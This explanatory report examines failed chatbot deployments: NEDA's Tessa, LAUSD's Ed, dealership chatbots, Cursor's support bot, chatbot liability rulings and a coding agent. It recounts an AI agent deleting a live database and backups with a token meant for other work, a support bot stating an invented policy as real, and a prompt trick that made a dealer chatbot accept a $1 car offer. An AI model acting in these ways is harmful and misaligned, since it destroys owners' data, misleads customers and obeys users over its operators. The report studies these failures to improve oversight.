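NEDA's leaders described Tessa's new role inconsistently. The board chair told helpline staff to expect "a transition to Tessa" around 1 June, and NEDA emailed volunteers about a pivot to AI-assisted technology. Liz Thompson, the chief executive, later said it was "simply not true" that Tessa was replacing the helpline. Fitzsimmons-Craft had told reporters that Tessa taught strategies for coping with body image and, perhaps unlike the helpline, was not an open-ended listener. Whatever NEDA intended, it was closing the helpline and pointing people to Tessa, so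 some of them were bound to ask Tessa the questions they would have asked a volunteer. Faith Fischetti, a volunteer, tried Tessa after getting the email and received links unrelated to her questions.

### The weight-loss advice

News of the closure led many people to try the chatbot. Over Memorial Day weekend in late May, Sharon Maxwell, an eating disorder consultant who had been ill herself for years, asked it for healthy eating tips. According to Upworthy Science's *Can AI chatbots help with eating disorders?*, she also asked whether she could lose weight safely without triggering her eating disorder. Tessa answered yes. It recommended losing one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned, and suggested measuring her body with calipers.

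NEDA's head of communications, Sarah Chase, had told Gizmodo that Tessa "can't go off script". According to Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline Takes Down Chatbot After Its Advice Goes Horribly Wrong*, when Maxwell posted about the conversation, Chase called the post a lie, then apologized after seeing the screenshots. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, got similar advice when she tried the chatbot. Unlike New York's mayor, who kept a faulty chatbot running, NEDA took Tessa down less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent it the screenshots.

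Michiel Rauws, the chief executive of Cass, said the new feature drew only on authoritative sources and that its answers carried disclaimers. The answer Maxwell received included a suggestion to consult a healthcare provider. But ordinary advice for the general public can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder, because a focus on losing weight worsens the illness. A reviewer who checked the answer only against reputable diet guidance might well have approved it.

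Thompson played down how often this had happened. In an email quoted in VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm*, she said traffic had risen by 600%, that bad actors had been trying to trick Tessa, and that only 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages were "off messaging". That is about 25 messages. The percentage is a poor measure of the risk to someone who asks about losing weight, since the other messages could have been about anything. Maxwell's questions were ones a person with an eating disorder might be expected to ask an eating disorder charity, not tricks.

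### What the vendor changed and who knew

The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023) reports that Cass added an AI component to its chatbots, including Tessa, in 2022, after NEDA had launched Tessa. Rauws described it as an "enhanced question and answer feature" that came with a systems upgrade, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). Cass made a launch decision when it switched the feature on, because the feature used generative AI and Tessa could now produce sentences nobody had written or read beforehand.

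Rauws says NEDA's contract covered the change. Thompson says Cass never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it. The press accounts don't quote the contract, but both could be right, because a contract can let a vendor upgrade its software without telling the customer. NEDA paid nothing for the service, which probably left it with little bargaining power over the terms. The researchers don't seem to have known about the change either. After reading Maxwell's conversation, Fitzsimmons-Craft could only guess that there had been a bug or that someone had turned on "some ChatGPT-like functionality", as she put it in KATC's *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns harmful*.

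There was an earlier sign of trouble in October 2022, when Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating disorder charity, reported that Tessa had told her to choose healthy snacks such as fruit over "unhealthy" ones like crisps. The wording was quickly removed. Rauws says it was part of Tessa's prewritten script and had nothing to do with generative AI. Fitzsimmons-Craft says her team never wrote it. If both accounts are true, someone outside her team had added text to Tessa, and a change log of the kind Chan and colleagues recommended would have shown who. If NEDA had pressed in October to find out who wrote the text, it might have discovered the generative feature seven months before Maxwell did.

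Rauws also says that in early 2023 NEDA reported a bad answer from the new feature, which Cass fixed. Thompson says she doesn't know what incident he means. If Rauws is right, someone at NEDA had seen a generated answer, though they may have mistaken it for a badly written scripted one.

### Why the trial no longer applied

The trial supported offering the scripted course to women like those who took part. By May 2023 almost everything about that arrangement was different.

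| | In the trial | On NEDA's website, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | All written in advance | Some composed by a generative model |
| Users | Women at high risk, average age 21, without an eating disorder | Anyone who visited, including people with one |
| Task | Lead the user through a course | Also answer whatever the user asked |
| Alternative | A waiting list | A helpline with staff and volunteers |

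The change to the replies alone was enough to make the trial inadequate evidence about the altered chatbot, because the trial had no data on generated answers. The researchers had trusted Tessa largely because they had read its possible replies in advance and corrected it after reading the ones it sent. The eight scripted conversations may still have worked as well as before, but that wouldn't have made the answers to Maxwell any safer.

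Even with the original scripts, Tessa would have been a poor fit for some of the people who used the helpline. Volunteers had talked with children of 11 and with people who were suicidal, but the team had designed the course for women aged 18 to 30 who were not yet ill. It is unclear how strictly NEDA limited Tessa to that group. Fitzsimmons-Craft told MDedge before the launch that NEDA would also offer it to people who screened positive for an eating disorder, but The Wall Street Journal reported after the launch that it was meant only for those at risk. Maxwell says she told Tessa about her eating disorder and got the diet advice anyway.

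The task had changed too. Tessa asked the questions in the course, but people looking for a helpline have questions of their own. Chan and colleagues had found that Tessa handled users' questions badly, often replying that it didn't have an answer yet. Adding a generative feature was a reasonable way to try to fix this, and the researchers themselves had suggested AI-written conversation as a later step if the chatbot proved effective. But the feature needed its own tests, because Tessa had never been good at answering open questions.

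Doing better than a waiting list doesn't show that a chatbot can replace a trained volunteer. The best argument for Tessa is that someone who waits 11 days for a reply is in a similar position to someone on a waiting list. That argument supports running the scripted course alongside the helpline, as NEDA had been doing.

The trial was also too small to rule out rare harms. Even if none of the 352 women who used Tessa had been harmed, the true rate of harm could have been as high as about 0.85%, or about 600 cases among 70,000 people.

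### Which checks NEDA could have afforded

The easiest protection is a written promise from the vendor to give notice before it changes the model, the scripts or the features. Asking for one takes an email and perhaps an awkward conversation, even if the service is free. (The section on how US cities buy AI covers contract templates.) Notice only helps if someone at the charity reads it and understands that a "systems upgrade" might mean the chatbot can now generate its own answers. A better clause would name the changes that matter, starting with any move from prewritten to generated text.

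A charity can also ask for a fixed version that changes only when the charity accepts a new one. For a scripted chatbot, the vendor mostly just has to leave the scripts alone. This is harder when the vendor rents a language model, because the model's supplier may retire the old version. A vendor that runs one platform for many customers may also refuse to maintain a separate copy for a customer that doesn't pay. A small charity might settle for having new features switched off by default.

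Retesting after each update is more work, but much less than a trial. NEDA's helpline staff knew what people with eating disorders ask and could have written fifty questions in an afternoon. The choice of questions matters more than the number. If 0.1% of messages are bad, fifty typical messages have only about a 5% chance of including a bad one. Maxwell and Conason found the fault by asking about food and weight, which any helpline volunteer would have thought to try. Tessa began its first reply to Maxwell by calling itself an "AI-powered chatbot", which should have made anyone comparing the reply with the researchers' scripts suspicious. Alaska's court system, a later case, also had to recheck its chatbot after model updates.

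Reading transcripts would also have taken little time. Chan and colleagues spent at most 60 hours over six months on their review, plus eight one-hour meetings and the time needed to make fixes. Their study had roughly 270 users a month. Thompson's figure of 5,289 users in about fifteen months puts Tessa's traffic at NEDA at about 350 a month, so a similar review there might have taken ten to fifteen hours a month. But the reviewers would have needed to know the subject, and NEDA was laying off the people who did.

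A small charity can't run a new randomized trial after every update. Its own tests can show that an updated version is unfit to launch, but not that it still prevents eating disorders. If the vendor changes the course itself, the charity has to go back to the researchers or stop claiming that a trial supports it.

The last protection is the right to refuse a change or to leave. NEDA withdrew Tessa within a day. But it was closing the helpline at the same time, which left people with a screening tool, a resource map and a crisis text line run by another nonprofit. A charity can refuse an update much more easily if it has kept another service running.

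### After the withdrawal

Thompson said Tessa would stay offline until NEDA and the researchers had revalidated all its content. A NEDA spokesperson later told Upworthy Science that the chatbot would return only once NEDA was confident it would run on its original rule-based approach.

The researchers have continued with two chatbot projects hosted by a different vendor, the mental health company Wysa. WashU's *Eating disorder chat tool could improve access to care* (2025) describes a five-year, $3.7 million project to develop a chatbot for people who have an eating disorder and are not in treatment. It is again a closed system with expert-written conversations, and Fitzsimmons-Craft says it is not generative "at this stage". The team plans to test it with about 800 people. The team is also adapting its prevention chatbot for 13- to 17-year-olds, with a new randomized trial of 400 participants,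 according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Adolescent Chatbot (EMBody)*. In both projects, a new group of users gets a new trial. The researchers plan to pass the first chatbot to nonprofits for public use, and those nonprofits will need to agree with whoever runs it on what can change after the trial ends.

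## Los Angeles schools' Ed: a launch that depended on one start-up

The Los Angeles Unified School District introduced its chatbot, Ed, in March 2024 and switched it off less than three months later, after AllHere, the Boston start-up that built it, ran out of money and furloughed most of its staff. The district is the second largest in the United States and has lawyers, IT staff and its own inspector general. But because it relied on AllHere to build, supervise and maintain Ed, it was about as exposed to its vendor's failure as a charity with a single supplier.

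### What Ed was meant to do

Ed was both a web portal and a chatbot. The portal put a student's grades, assignments, academic recommendations and mental health referrals behind a single login. The chatbot, drawn as a smiling sun, would answer questions from the same records, such as what grade a child had in maths, and nudge students who were late for the bus or often absent. At the launch, district superintendent Alberto Carvalho told parents and students, "We know it will succeed," according to The Markup's *California’s Two Biggest School Districts Botched AI deals* (2024).

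The working chatbot was more limited. Tony Aguilar, the district's chief of special education, said it answered only questions it recognized and might otherwise reply "Ask your teacher", according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD shelves its hyped AI chatbot to help students*. Dan Chang, a maths teacher who was running for the school board, told Chapman (2024), in *LA Unified faces criticism after collapse of splashy AI tool “Ed”*, that it mostly gave parents general information available elsewhere on the district's website. Refusing unfamiliar questions is a sensible precaution, but a chatbot that does so falls well short of a personal assistant for every student.

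After the shutdown, the district described Ed more modestly, as a portal with reminders and nudges to tackle absenteeism and falling grades. To test whether Ed reduced absenteeism, the district could have compared attendance among families who had Ed with attendance among similar families who didn't. It has published no such comparison, and its spokesperson refused to tell The Markup how well the chatbot had performed or how many people had used it. Carvalho maintained that the product worked, saying everybody he had spoken with had told him so.

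### The tender and the contract

The district chose AllHere over two other bidders in a competitive tender, according to Government Technology. The school board approved the contract in mid-2023. It began on 1 July 2023 with a two-year term and three one-year options to renew, and was worth up to $6.2 million over the five years, according to LA School Report.

Joanna Smith-Griffin, a former teacher, founded AllHere in 2016. Its main product sent parents automated text messages, for instance when a child missed school. Ed had to draw on live records from several district systems, including the software that tracks special education services. LA School Report called Ed "in a different class entirely" from the company's earlier work.

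How the relationship began is in dispute. *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal* (Keierleber and Moore, 2026) describes a calendar invitation for a meeting between AllHere and senior district staff in January 2023, five months before the board voted. Debra Kerr, an AllHere sales consultant who had known Carvalho for years, sent the invitation. The reporters could not confirm that the meeting took place, and Carvalho says he had no role in choosing AllHere. Buyers often talk to vendors before a tender, so the invitation doesn't show that anyone broke a rule. But if early contact gave AllHere an advantage, its winning the tender is weaker evidence of merit.

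### Three months in service

Carvalho unveiled Ed on 20 March 2024, less than nine months after the contract began. He said the chatbot would be available immediately to 55,000 students in 101 schools, and to the whole district by autumn. According to Education Week (2024), only students over 13 who had completed a course on using AI could chat with it. The district later said a small number of schools had each tried it with a sample of students and parents. In July the Los Angeles Times had trouble finding anyone who had used any part of the system since the launch.

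On 14 June AllHere furloughed most of its roughly 50 employees. Smith-Griffin was no longer chief executive. AllHere had supplied the human moderators who oversaw the chatbot. District officials told Chapman they took it offline because nobody at the company was left to supervise it. That was the right decision, since the alternative was to let an unsupervised chatbot talk to children. The portal stayed up, and families could still find the same information through its menus.

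The district says it disabled the chatbot on 14 June, the day it learned of AllHere's troubles, but that date is uncertain. On 20 June AllHere's chief technology officer wrote that he had stayed on with a very small team to prevent interruptions to Ed. The 74, the education news site that broke the story of AllHere's collapse, asked the district for documents showing when the chatbot was disabled but got no reply.

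By then the district had paid about $3 million, nearly half the contract's maximum, in the first year of a possible five. Officials said the payments were appropriate for the work AllHere had done. Early payments on a software project are often large because most of the development happens first, but the district had paid for that work before many families had used Ed.

### The bankruptcy and the criminal investigations

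AllHere filed for bankruptcy in September 2024. Its largest creditor was Kerr, who claimed a $630,000 commission that the company disputed.

In November federal prosecutors charged Smith-Griffin with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. The alleged victims are AllHere's investors, not the school district. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (2024), she inflated the company's finances to obtain millions of dollars. Law360's *AI School Tech Founder Stole $10M From Investors, DOJ Says* (2024) puts the sum at nearly $10 million and dates the alleged fraud from 2020 to May 2024, a period that includes the tender and the launch. Smith-Griffin pleaded not guilty in December 2024. The court postponed conferences three times in 2025 so that both sides could discuss a resolution. Keierleber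 and Moore found no activity in the court file between late September 2025 and March 2026.

On 25 February 2026 the FBI searched Carvalho's home and office, and Kerr's home in Florida. Two days later the school board put Carvalho on paid leave. The warrants are sealed, but law enforcement sources told the Los Angeles Times that the investigation concerns, at least in part, Carvalho's dealings with a contractor connected to the chatbot. Carvalho denied wrongdoing through his lawyers in March and asked for his job back. He resigned on 21 June. Blume (2026) reported in *Carvalho Resigns as L.A. Unified Superintendent Amid Federal Investigation* that prosecutors had charged neither him nor Kerr and that the investigation was continuing. News coverage up to early December 2026 appears to report no later charges against either of them, and no plea deal or trial for Smith-Griffin.

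The public has learned very little from the district's own inquiries. In July 2024 Carvalho promised a task force of independent experts that would take about three months to work out what had gone wrong. Nineteen months later the task force had published no findings. The inspector general also opened an inquiry, but the office's annual reports for 2024 and 2025 do not mention AllHere. The district's 2013 plan to give every student an iPad had also faltered, amid low classroom use and an FBI investigation that ended without charges, according to *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief's Departure* (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026).

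### What the chatbot did with a greeting

AllHere laid off Chris Whiteley, its senior director of software engineering, in April 2024. He then warned the district, its inspector general and state education officials about how Ed handled student records. He told Keierleber (2024), in *Whistleblower*, that nobody had replied. The inspector general's staff interviewed him on 2 July, the day after that article appeared.

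Whiteley's main allegation was that whenever a student asked Ed anything, it pulled in all the personal information the district held about the student and the student's family. Even typing "Hello" triggered this, he told the Los Angeles Times (*Carvalho, who unplugged school AI chatbot, wants task force*). Keierleber (2024) reports in *L.A. schools probe charges its hyped, now-defunct AI chatbot misused student data* that if a mother of ten asked about her youngest son's timetable, the software processed data about all ten children. Whiteley also said the system sent seven of eight requests to servers abroad and shared students' details with other companies unnecessarily.

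If he is right, Ed violated *data minimization*, the principle that a system should collect and process only the personal information a task requires. A language model knows nothing about a particular student until other software adds that student's records to the *prompt*, the text sent to the model. The easy way to build such a chatbot is to add the whole record every time and leave the model to pick out the relevant parts. A safer system works out what the user is asking, checks that this user may see the answer, and fetches only the fields needed, such as the student's school and route for a question about a bus. It would fetch no records to answer a greeting.

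Sending all the records in the prompt is a reason not to launch, even if no data has leaked. The records could leak from any company that handles or logs the prompt, and the exposure grows with each conversation. The model may also include a sibling's details in an answer. Whiteley said, "The product worked, right, but it worked by cheating." An ordinary test set could miss this fault, because someone who scores only the answers will see a correct timetable and mark it as a pass.

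The check is quick if the vendor cooperates. Someone at the district logs in as an invented student, types "Hello", and reads the full prompt the system sends and the list of servers that receive it. Repeating this for the twenty most common questions would probably take an afternoon. If the vendor can't or won't show the prompt, the buyer has a good reason to wait.

Whiteley's account is credible but unproven. He had lost his job and described his treatment at AllHere as abusive, so he had reason to be angry with the company. But he gave The 74 source code that showed prompts going to foreign servers, and he volunteered that he knew of no actual breach. AllHere denied the allegations, according to Carvalho, who called them disturbing and said such shortcuts would break the contract.

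The district said it took the concerns seriously and that AllHere could not store student data outside the country without written consent. That response described what the contract allowed, not what the software did. It also did not address Whiteley's main complaint that servers abroad processed the data, which a company can do without storing it there. The contract also said the chatbot would discourage families from typing in personal details, but the records Whiteley was worried about came from the district's own databases.

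### What a tender tests and what it missed

In a tender, vendors compete for a contract by submitting proposals and prices, which the buyer scores. (The section on how US cities buy AI covers the procedure.) Buyers may also call references and watch a demonstration. These steps are useful, but none was likely to uncover the problems that caused Ed to fail.

| Part of a tender | What it can show | What it leaves open for a project like Ed |
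|---|---|---|
| Price | What each vendor would charge | Whether the vendor can do the work for that money and stay in business |
| Written proposal | Whether the vendor understands the job | Whether it has done a similar job before |
| References | Whether earlier customers were satisfied | Whether success with text messages carries over to a chatbot |
| Demonstration | Whether the software can answer prepared questions | What data it sends, and how it copes with thousands of real records |

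Nobody outside the district can say exactly how it scored AllHere. The 74 asked for the bids and evaluation records in September 2024. In February 2026, a district paralegal wrote back to ask whether the reporters still wanted them. The district may have made checks it has never described, so gaps in its vetting have to be inferred from what happened afterwards.

AllHere's most visible gap was in delivering at scale. In EdSurge's *An Education Chatbot Company Collapsed. Where Did the Student Data Go?* (2024), an education technology analyst named Feldstein said that gathering information from many school systems is the well-known hard part of the job, and that he saw no evidence AllHere had experience of it. He guessed that the promised system could cost around $60 million, ten times what the district was paying. Even an estimate of three times the price should make a buyer ask what the vendor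 has left out. In Education Week (2024), a technology specialist named Gay recommended asking for references from districts that had used the company for similar projects, and for a demonstration of similar tools it had built. AllHere would have struggled to meet either request if "similar" meant a chatbot connected to live student records.

The vendor's finances are harder to judge. A start-up funded by investors can be honest and competent but still be three months from closing. The buyer can ask how many months of cash the company has, how much of its income depends on this contract, and whether an outside accountant has audited the figures. Small buyers rarely have anyone who can interpret the answers, though a charity's treasurer or a school district's finance office could understand the basic ones.

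A tender also doesn't normally establish who will run the system if the vendor disappears. In Los Angeles, the moderators and the people who extended the chatbot's knowledge all worked for AllHere, which the district could have learned from a staffing list. Whiteley asked how smaller districts were supposed to audit new products if the second-largest district couldn't. Smaller districts could at least ask vendors for a staffing list.

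### Whether fraud would have defeated any check

Carvalho's defenders could fairly say that the district was dealing with an alleged fraud. Prosecutors say Smith-Griffin deceived even the venture capitalists who put $12 million into AllHere. Time magazine named AllHere one of the world's top education technology companies two months before it collapsed. A school district that asked for the company's accounts in 2023 might have been reassured by false ones.

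If the charges are true, this is a good defence on money, but it may be a weaker one on customers. According to O'Donoghue, in *CEO of AllHere, promising education AI chatbot, charged with defrauding investors*, prosecutors also accuse Smith-Griffin of falsifying the client base. AllHere's clients were school systems, and a superintendent's office can call another school system more easily than an investor can. The office would have to choose whom to call from the full list of claimed customers, because a vendor picks its own references. It is unclear whether AllHere gave Los Angeles the same list it gave investors.

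The alleged fraud also does not explain the other gaps. False accounts would not have hidden the student records in a prompt, AllHere's lack of experience with this kind of system, or the supervision of the chatbot by AllHere's own employees. Honest start-ups often fail too, so the district needed a plan for AllHere's closure whether or not it trusted the company's accounts.

The district probably could not have known AllHere's true revenue if someone was falsifying it, or predicted the week the money would run out. Whiteley's warnings came too late to prevent the launch, but they could have led the district to pause Ed weeks before AllHere's collapse forced it to. AllHere also laid off Whiteley, its senior director of software engineering, within six weeks of the launch. That was another warning sign, and a contract can require a vendor to tell the customer when it loses someone in such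 a post.

### What a pilot and a continuity plan would have limited

Ed's launch was officially a pilot, but it covered 55,000 students, and the district published no targets that Ed had to meet before it went further. Natalie Milman, a professor of educational technology leadership at George Washington University, told Peetz Stephens and colleagues that districts should test a tool with a smaller group and get feedback from its users. It would have been sensible to test Ed first with invented students, which would have exposed the "Hello" problem without putting any child's records at risk. Staff could have tried it next, followed by one or two schools for a term. Few families seem to have used Ed, which limited the harm, but this was apparently because the rollout stalled.

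Launching in stages can also limit a buyer's losses if it pays stage by stage. If the district had held back half of the $3 million until Ed had worked for a term in its first schools, it would still have had $1.5 million in June 2024, although no pilot would have kept AllHere in business. But a start-up short of cash may refuse such terms, charge more, or collapse sooner. If AllHere had refused, the district would at least have learned something about the company's finances before the launch.

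A *continuity plan* sets out how an organization will keep a service running, or close it safely, if the vendor fails. Los Angeles had part of one. Its contract gave the district ownership of the chatbot and a 2% royalty if other districts bought it, and the portal could run without the chatbot. But to run the chatbot without the vendor, the district would also have needed a current copy of the code and instructions, control of the hosting accounts, moderators it could pay directly, and at least one employee who had practised restarting the system. The district said in July 2024 that the chatbot would return once human oversight was back in place. By March 2026, Keierleber and Moore could not establish what had happened to it.

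Ed may not have been worth keeping. Whiteley thought that its flaws could be fixed but that starting again might be more efficient. For a small organization, planning an orderly shutdown is usually more realistic than planning to take over a vendor's software. The plan should cover who switches the system off, where users go instead, and how the organization recovers its data and confirms that the vendor has deleted its copies. It is best to agree on the deletion early, because a bankrupt vendor may have no staff left to do it.

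AllHere's collapse also affected Miami-Dade County's school district, which Carvalho had led before he moved to Los Angeles. The district hired the company in 2022, after he left, under a $1.8 million contract. According to Government Technology's *AI Company Collected $1.6M from Miami-Dade Schools Before Bankruptcy*, the district's chatbot was working and had over 3,000 users when AllHere announced the furloughs. Officials withheld a final payment of about $200,000, removed the chat option from the district's app and threw away the leaflets that advertised it. They could not tell users what had happened because they had no way to contact them without AllHere. Regularly exporting the contact list would have prevented this problem at almost no cost.

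## Small businesses that let chatbots answer customers

The school districts that hired AllHere had purchasing offices and lawyers. In a small firm, the owner or a founder usually makes the launch decision alone, often by buying a monthly subscription and pasting a few lines of code into the firm's website. The vendor's terms are fixed, and the owner may test the chatbot only by typing in a few questions. This is often a sensible way to buy software, because an owner who dislikes the product can cancel the next month. But a chatbot makes statements to customers on the firm's behalf, and some newer tools can also change the firm's records.

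### A car for a dollar

In December 2023, Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California dealership, had a chat window on its website labelled "powered by ChatGPT". Fullpath, which sells marketing and sales software to car dealers, supplied the chatbot. According to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), Fullpath had offered such chatbots for about six months, and its chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, estimated that several hundred dealers used them.

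Chris White, a musician and software engineer who was looking at cars, asked the chatbot to write a computer program, and it did. His screenshots spread, and other people tried to make the chatbot misbehave. One of them, Chris Bakke, told it to end every reply, however ridiculous the question, by saying that the reply was a legally binding offer. He then offered $1 for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe, and the chatbot accepted. VentureBeat's *A Chevy for $1* puts the car's starting list price at $58,195.

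The trick works because a customer's wording can override the vendor's instructions. Business Insider noted that the $1 deal was not binding. The harm was mostly embarrassment, though the business also lost its chatbot temporarily.

Business Insider's account mentions no test by the dealership, where a salesperson knew only that something strange had happened on the website. On the Sunday after White's conversation, Horwitz at Fullpath received an automated alert about unusually high traffic on a client's site, and a few moments later an employee found the posts. Fullpath switched off the chatbot on that site and released an update to identify and ban pranksters. About a day after the first reports, the car news site The Autopian found that the chatbots were refusing questions unrelated to cars (*Chevy Dealer's AI Chatbot Allegedly Recommended Fords, Gave Free Access To ChatGPT*).

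A dealership could hardly have responded that fast on its own, so the subscription gave it some protection. The subscription also meant that many dealers shared the same weakness, and VentureBeat reported similar incidents at other dealerships.

Fullpath said its chatbot had blocked all of the more than 3,000 attempts to hack it that weekend and had never shared dealership data, according to The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership's AI Chatbot*. That can be true only if Bakke's conversation doesn't count as a hack. Horwitz also argued that ordinary shoppers ask about brake lights and service appointments. He's right that pranks are a poor guide to what shoppers see, but a chatbot that refuses pranksters may still give honest shoppers the wrong price.

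In 2026, Zack Giacomelli faced expensive repairs on his BMW and asked a Toronto dealership whether it would buy the car back. The dealership's chatbot, Quinn, texted him an offer of $27,162.79 (Canadian), and when he asked for $28,000, it replied that this sounded reasonable. Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026) explains that the chatbot had confused the amount he still owed on his car loan with the price the dealership would pay. A salesperson withdrew the offer and, according to the used-car dealers' association UCDA, offered $20,000 instead.

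The association believes no enforceable contract existed because Giacomelli made a counteroffer instead of accepting. It represents dealers, but its argument is standard. Giacomelli hadn't tried to trick anyone, and the dealership still honoured the original offer after the broadcaster CBC contacted it, at a cost of about $7,000.

### Cursor's invented login policy

Cursor is an AI tool for writing software. In April 2025, some of its users found that switching from one computer to another logged them out. One of them emailed customer support and got a reply from "Sam", an AI system, saying that each subscription covered only one device and calling this limit "a core security feature". The AI system had hallucinated this policy.

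The user didn't suspect that Sam was an AI, according to CCStartup's *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025), a reposted news report. When the user described the exchange on Reddit, other customers took it as official confirmation of a new rule. The rule would have disrupted the daily routine of the many programmers who work on several machines. Fortune describes reports of cancelled subscriptions and complaints about the lack of transparency. Michael Truell, a co-founder, then said on Reddit that the policy did not exist.

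Little is publicly known about what Cursor tested before it deployed Sam, but evidently nobody checked the reply against the company's rules before it reached a customer. Testing with past support questions might not have caught the problem, because a new fault leads customers to ask questions nobody has asked before. A better check is to ask the system ten questions that its documents don't answer. It should respond to all ten by saying that it doesn't know and will pass the question to a person. If it makes up an answer to even one, it isn't ready to answer support emails unsupervised.

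The chatbot's human name, Sam, made the error worse, because a customer who knew the reply was automatic might have asked for confirmation before telling thousands of people about it. Cursor could have labelled the replies as automatic at no cost, although the label wouldn't have corrected the error.

Cursor recovered, and by December 2025 investors valued it at $29 billion and Truell said an AI help desk was handling 80% of its employees' support tickets (Nolan, 2025, *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*). Employees are safer users for such a system because they can ask a colleague if they get an odd answer about company policy. A firm with forty customers would be hurt much more by a dozen cancellations than Cursor was.

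### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Neither the 2023 incident nor the 2025 one led to a ruling on who is responsible for a chatbot's mistakes. The best-known decision on that question concerns Air Canada, a very large company, but it matters for small firms because its reasoning doesn't depend on the company's size.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduced rate after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the page it linked to ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the refund within a week. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused to pay.

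Moffatt took the case, without a lawyer, to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. To win, Moffatt had to show five things:

- Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care.
- The chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading.
- Air Canada made the statement negligently.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on it.
- Moffatt lost money as a result.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Civil Resolution Tribunal member Christopher Rivers paraphrased this as a suggestion that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it a remarkable submission. He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether the information comes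 from a fixed page or a chatbot.

The airline also said the correct rule was one click away. Rivers replied that Air Canada hadn't explained why customers should check one part of its website against another, or how they could know which part to trust. That reasoning could count against any shop that relies, as New York did, on a notice telling customers to double-check the chatbot's answers.

Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02 in Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. (The decision contains two small slips in addition. By its own figures for fares and taxes, the damages should have been $670.88.)

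The decision binds no other court. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, and *A Word of Caution*, a note by the law firm McMillan, observes that it isn't clear whether the chatbot used AI at all. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care but did not describe what reasonable care would have looked like. A firm that had tested its chatbot and kept the results could therefore try to argue that it had been careful. Air Canada supplied neither evidence of this kind nor the contract terms it said protected it.

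### Rulings since Moffatt

A German court went further on 12 May 2026 in a case about Aesthetify, a beauty treatment company whose website chatbot answered questions and booked appointments. In April 2025 a consumer association asked the chatbot whether the company's two managing directors, who are doctors and media personalities, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said yes. When the question was rephrased, it gave the directors two more specialist titles, neither of which exists in Germany.

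The company argued in its defence that a contractor had built the chatbot, that it drew only on accurate text from the company's website, that it worked autonomously, and that customers know AI makes mistakes. These arguments appear in the judgment, which the association Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published. New York's mayor had also relied on the accuracy of the source pages when he launched MyCity.

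The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected all of this. It treated the chatbot as a technical tool that the company used to talk to customers, so the false statements were the company's own. The company had fixed the chatbot quickly after the complaint by adding an instruction and a filter that blocked the German word for a specialist doctor. The court took how easily it did this as proof that the company controlled what the chatbot told people. The court also did not accept that customers would be sceptical, finding that many people trust a computer's answer more because they think machines make fewer mistakes.

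The judges added that the company would have lost even if liability required a failure to check the chatbot's answers. Patients considering cosmetic treatment obviously want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, so the company should have made sure before first use that the chatbot answered that question correctly. This reasoning comes close to a legal duty to test obvious questions, but the court offered it only as a fallback argument. The court expressly left open whether a company is liable for answers that a user provokes with loaded questions, a description that fits the dollar Tahoe incident.

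Aesthetify could have avoided the lawsuit by paying the association €260 in costs and signing a promise, backed by a penalty, not to repeat the claims. The company fixed the chatbot but refused both requests, so it also had to pay the costs of the lawsuit and now faces fines of up to €250,000 for each further violation. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, so the ruling was not yet final in June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). Two weeks after the Hamm ruling, a Munich court, LG München I (2026), similarly held that a search engine's AI-written summaries are the operator's own content.

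DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no comparable decision in the United States as of June 2026. However, California's AB 316 (2025) bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable or who else was at fault. DLA Piper suggests that courts may be moving towards strict liability, which holds companies responsible even if they took care. That fits Hamm better than Moffatt, which was decided on negligence, and two cases are weak evidence of a trend. Still, a small firm would be unwise to count on blaming its vendor. Some AI laws exempt small firms, but these rulings applied older rules about misleading customers.

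### When the AI can act as well as answer

An *AI agent* is a system that uses other software to take actions, such as changing a booking or deleting a file. Small firms have started using agents, as they do chatbots, because they have more work than their staff can handle. Unlike a chatbot's wrong answer, which does damage only if someone believes it, an agent's wrong action takes effect immediately.

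In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, was using Cursor's agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in a *staging environment*, a practice copy of the system. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the agent ran into a problem with login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database and its backups, and deleting it took about nine seconds.

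The agent could do this because it found a *token*, a stored password that lets one program send commands to another. Crane says in his post, a copy of which is saved on Readwise, that he had created the token for routine work on web domains and would never have stored it if he had known it could delete live data. The most recent backup he could recover was three months old, so rental firms lost three months of reservations and PocketOS began rebuilding the records by hand.

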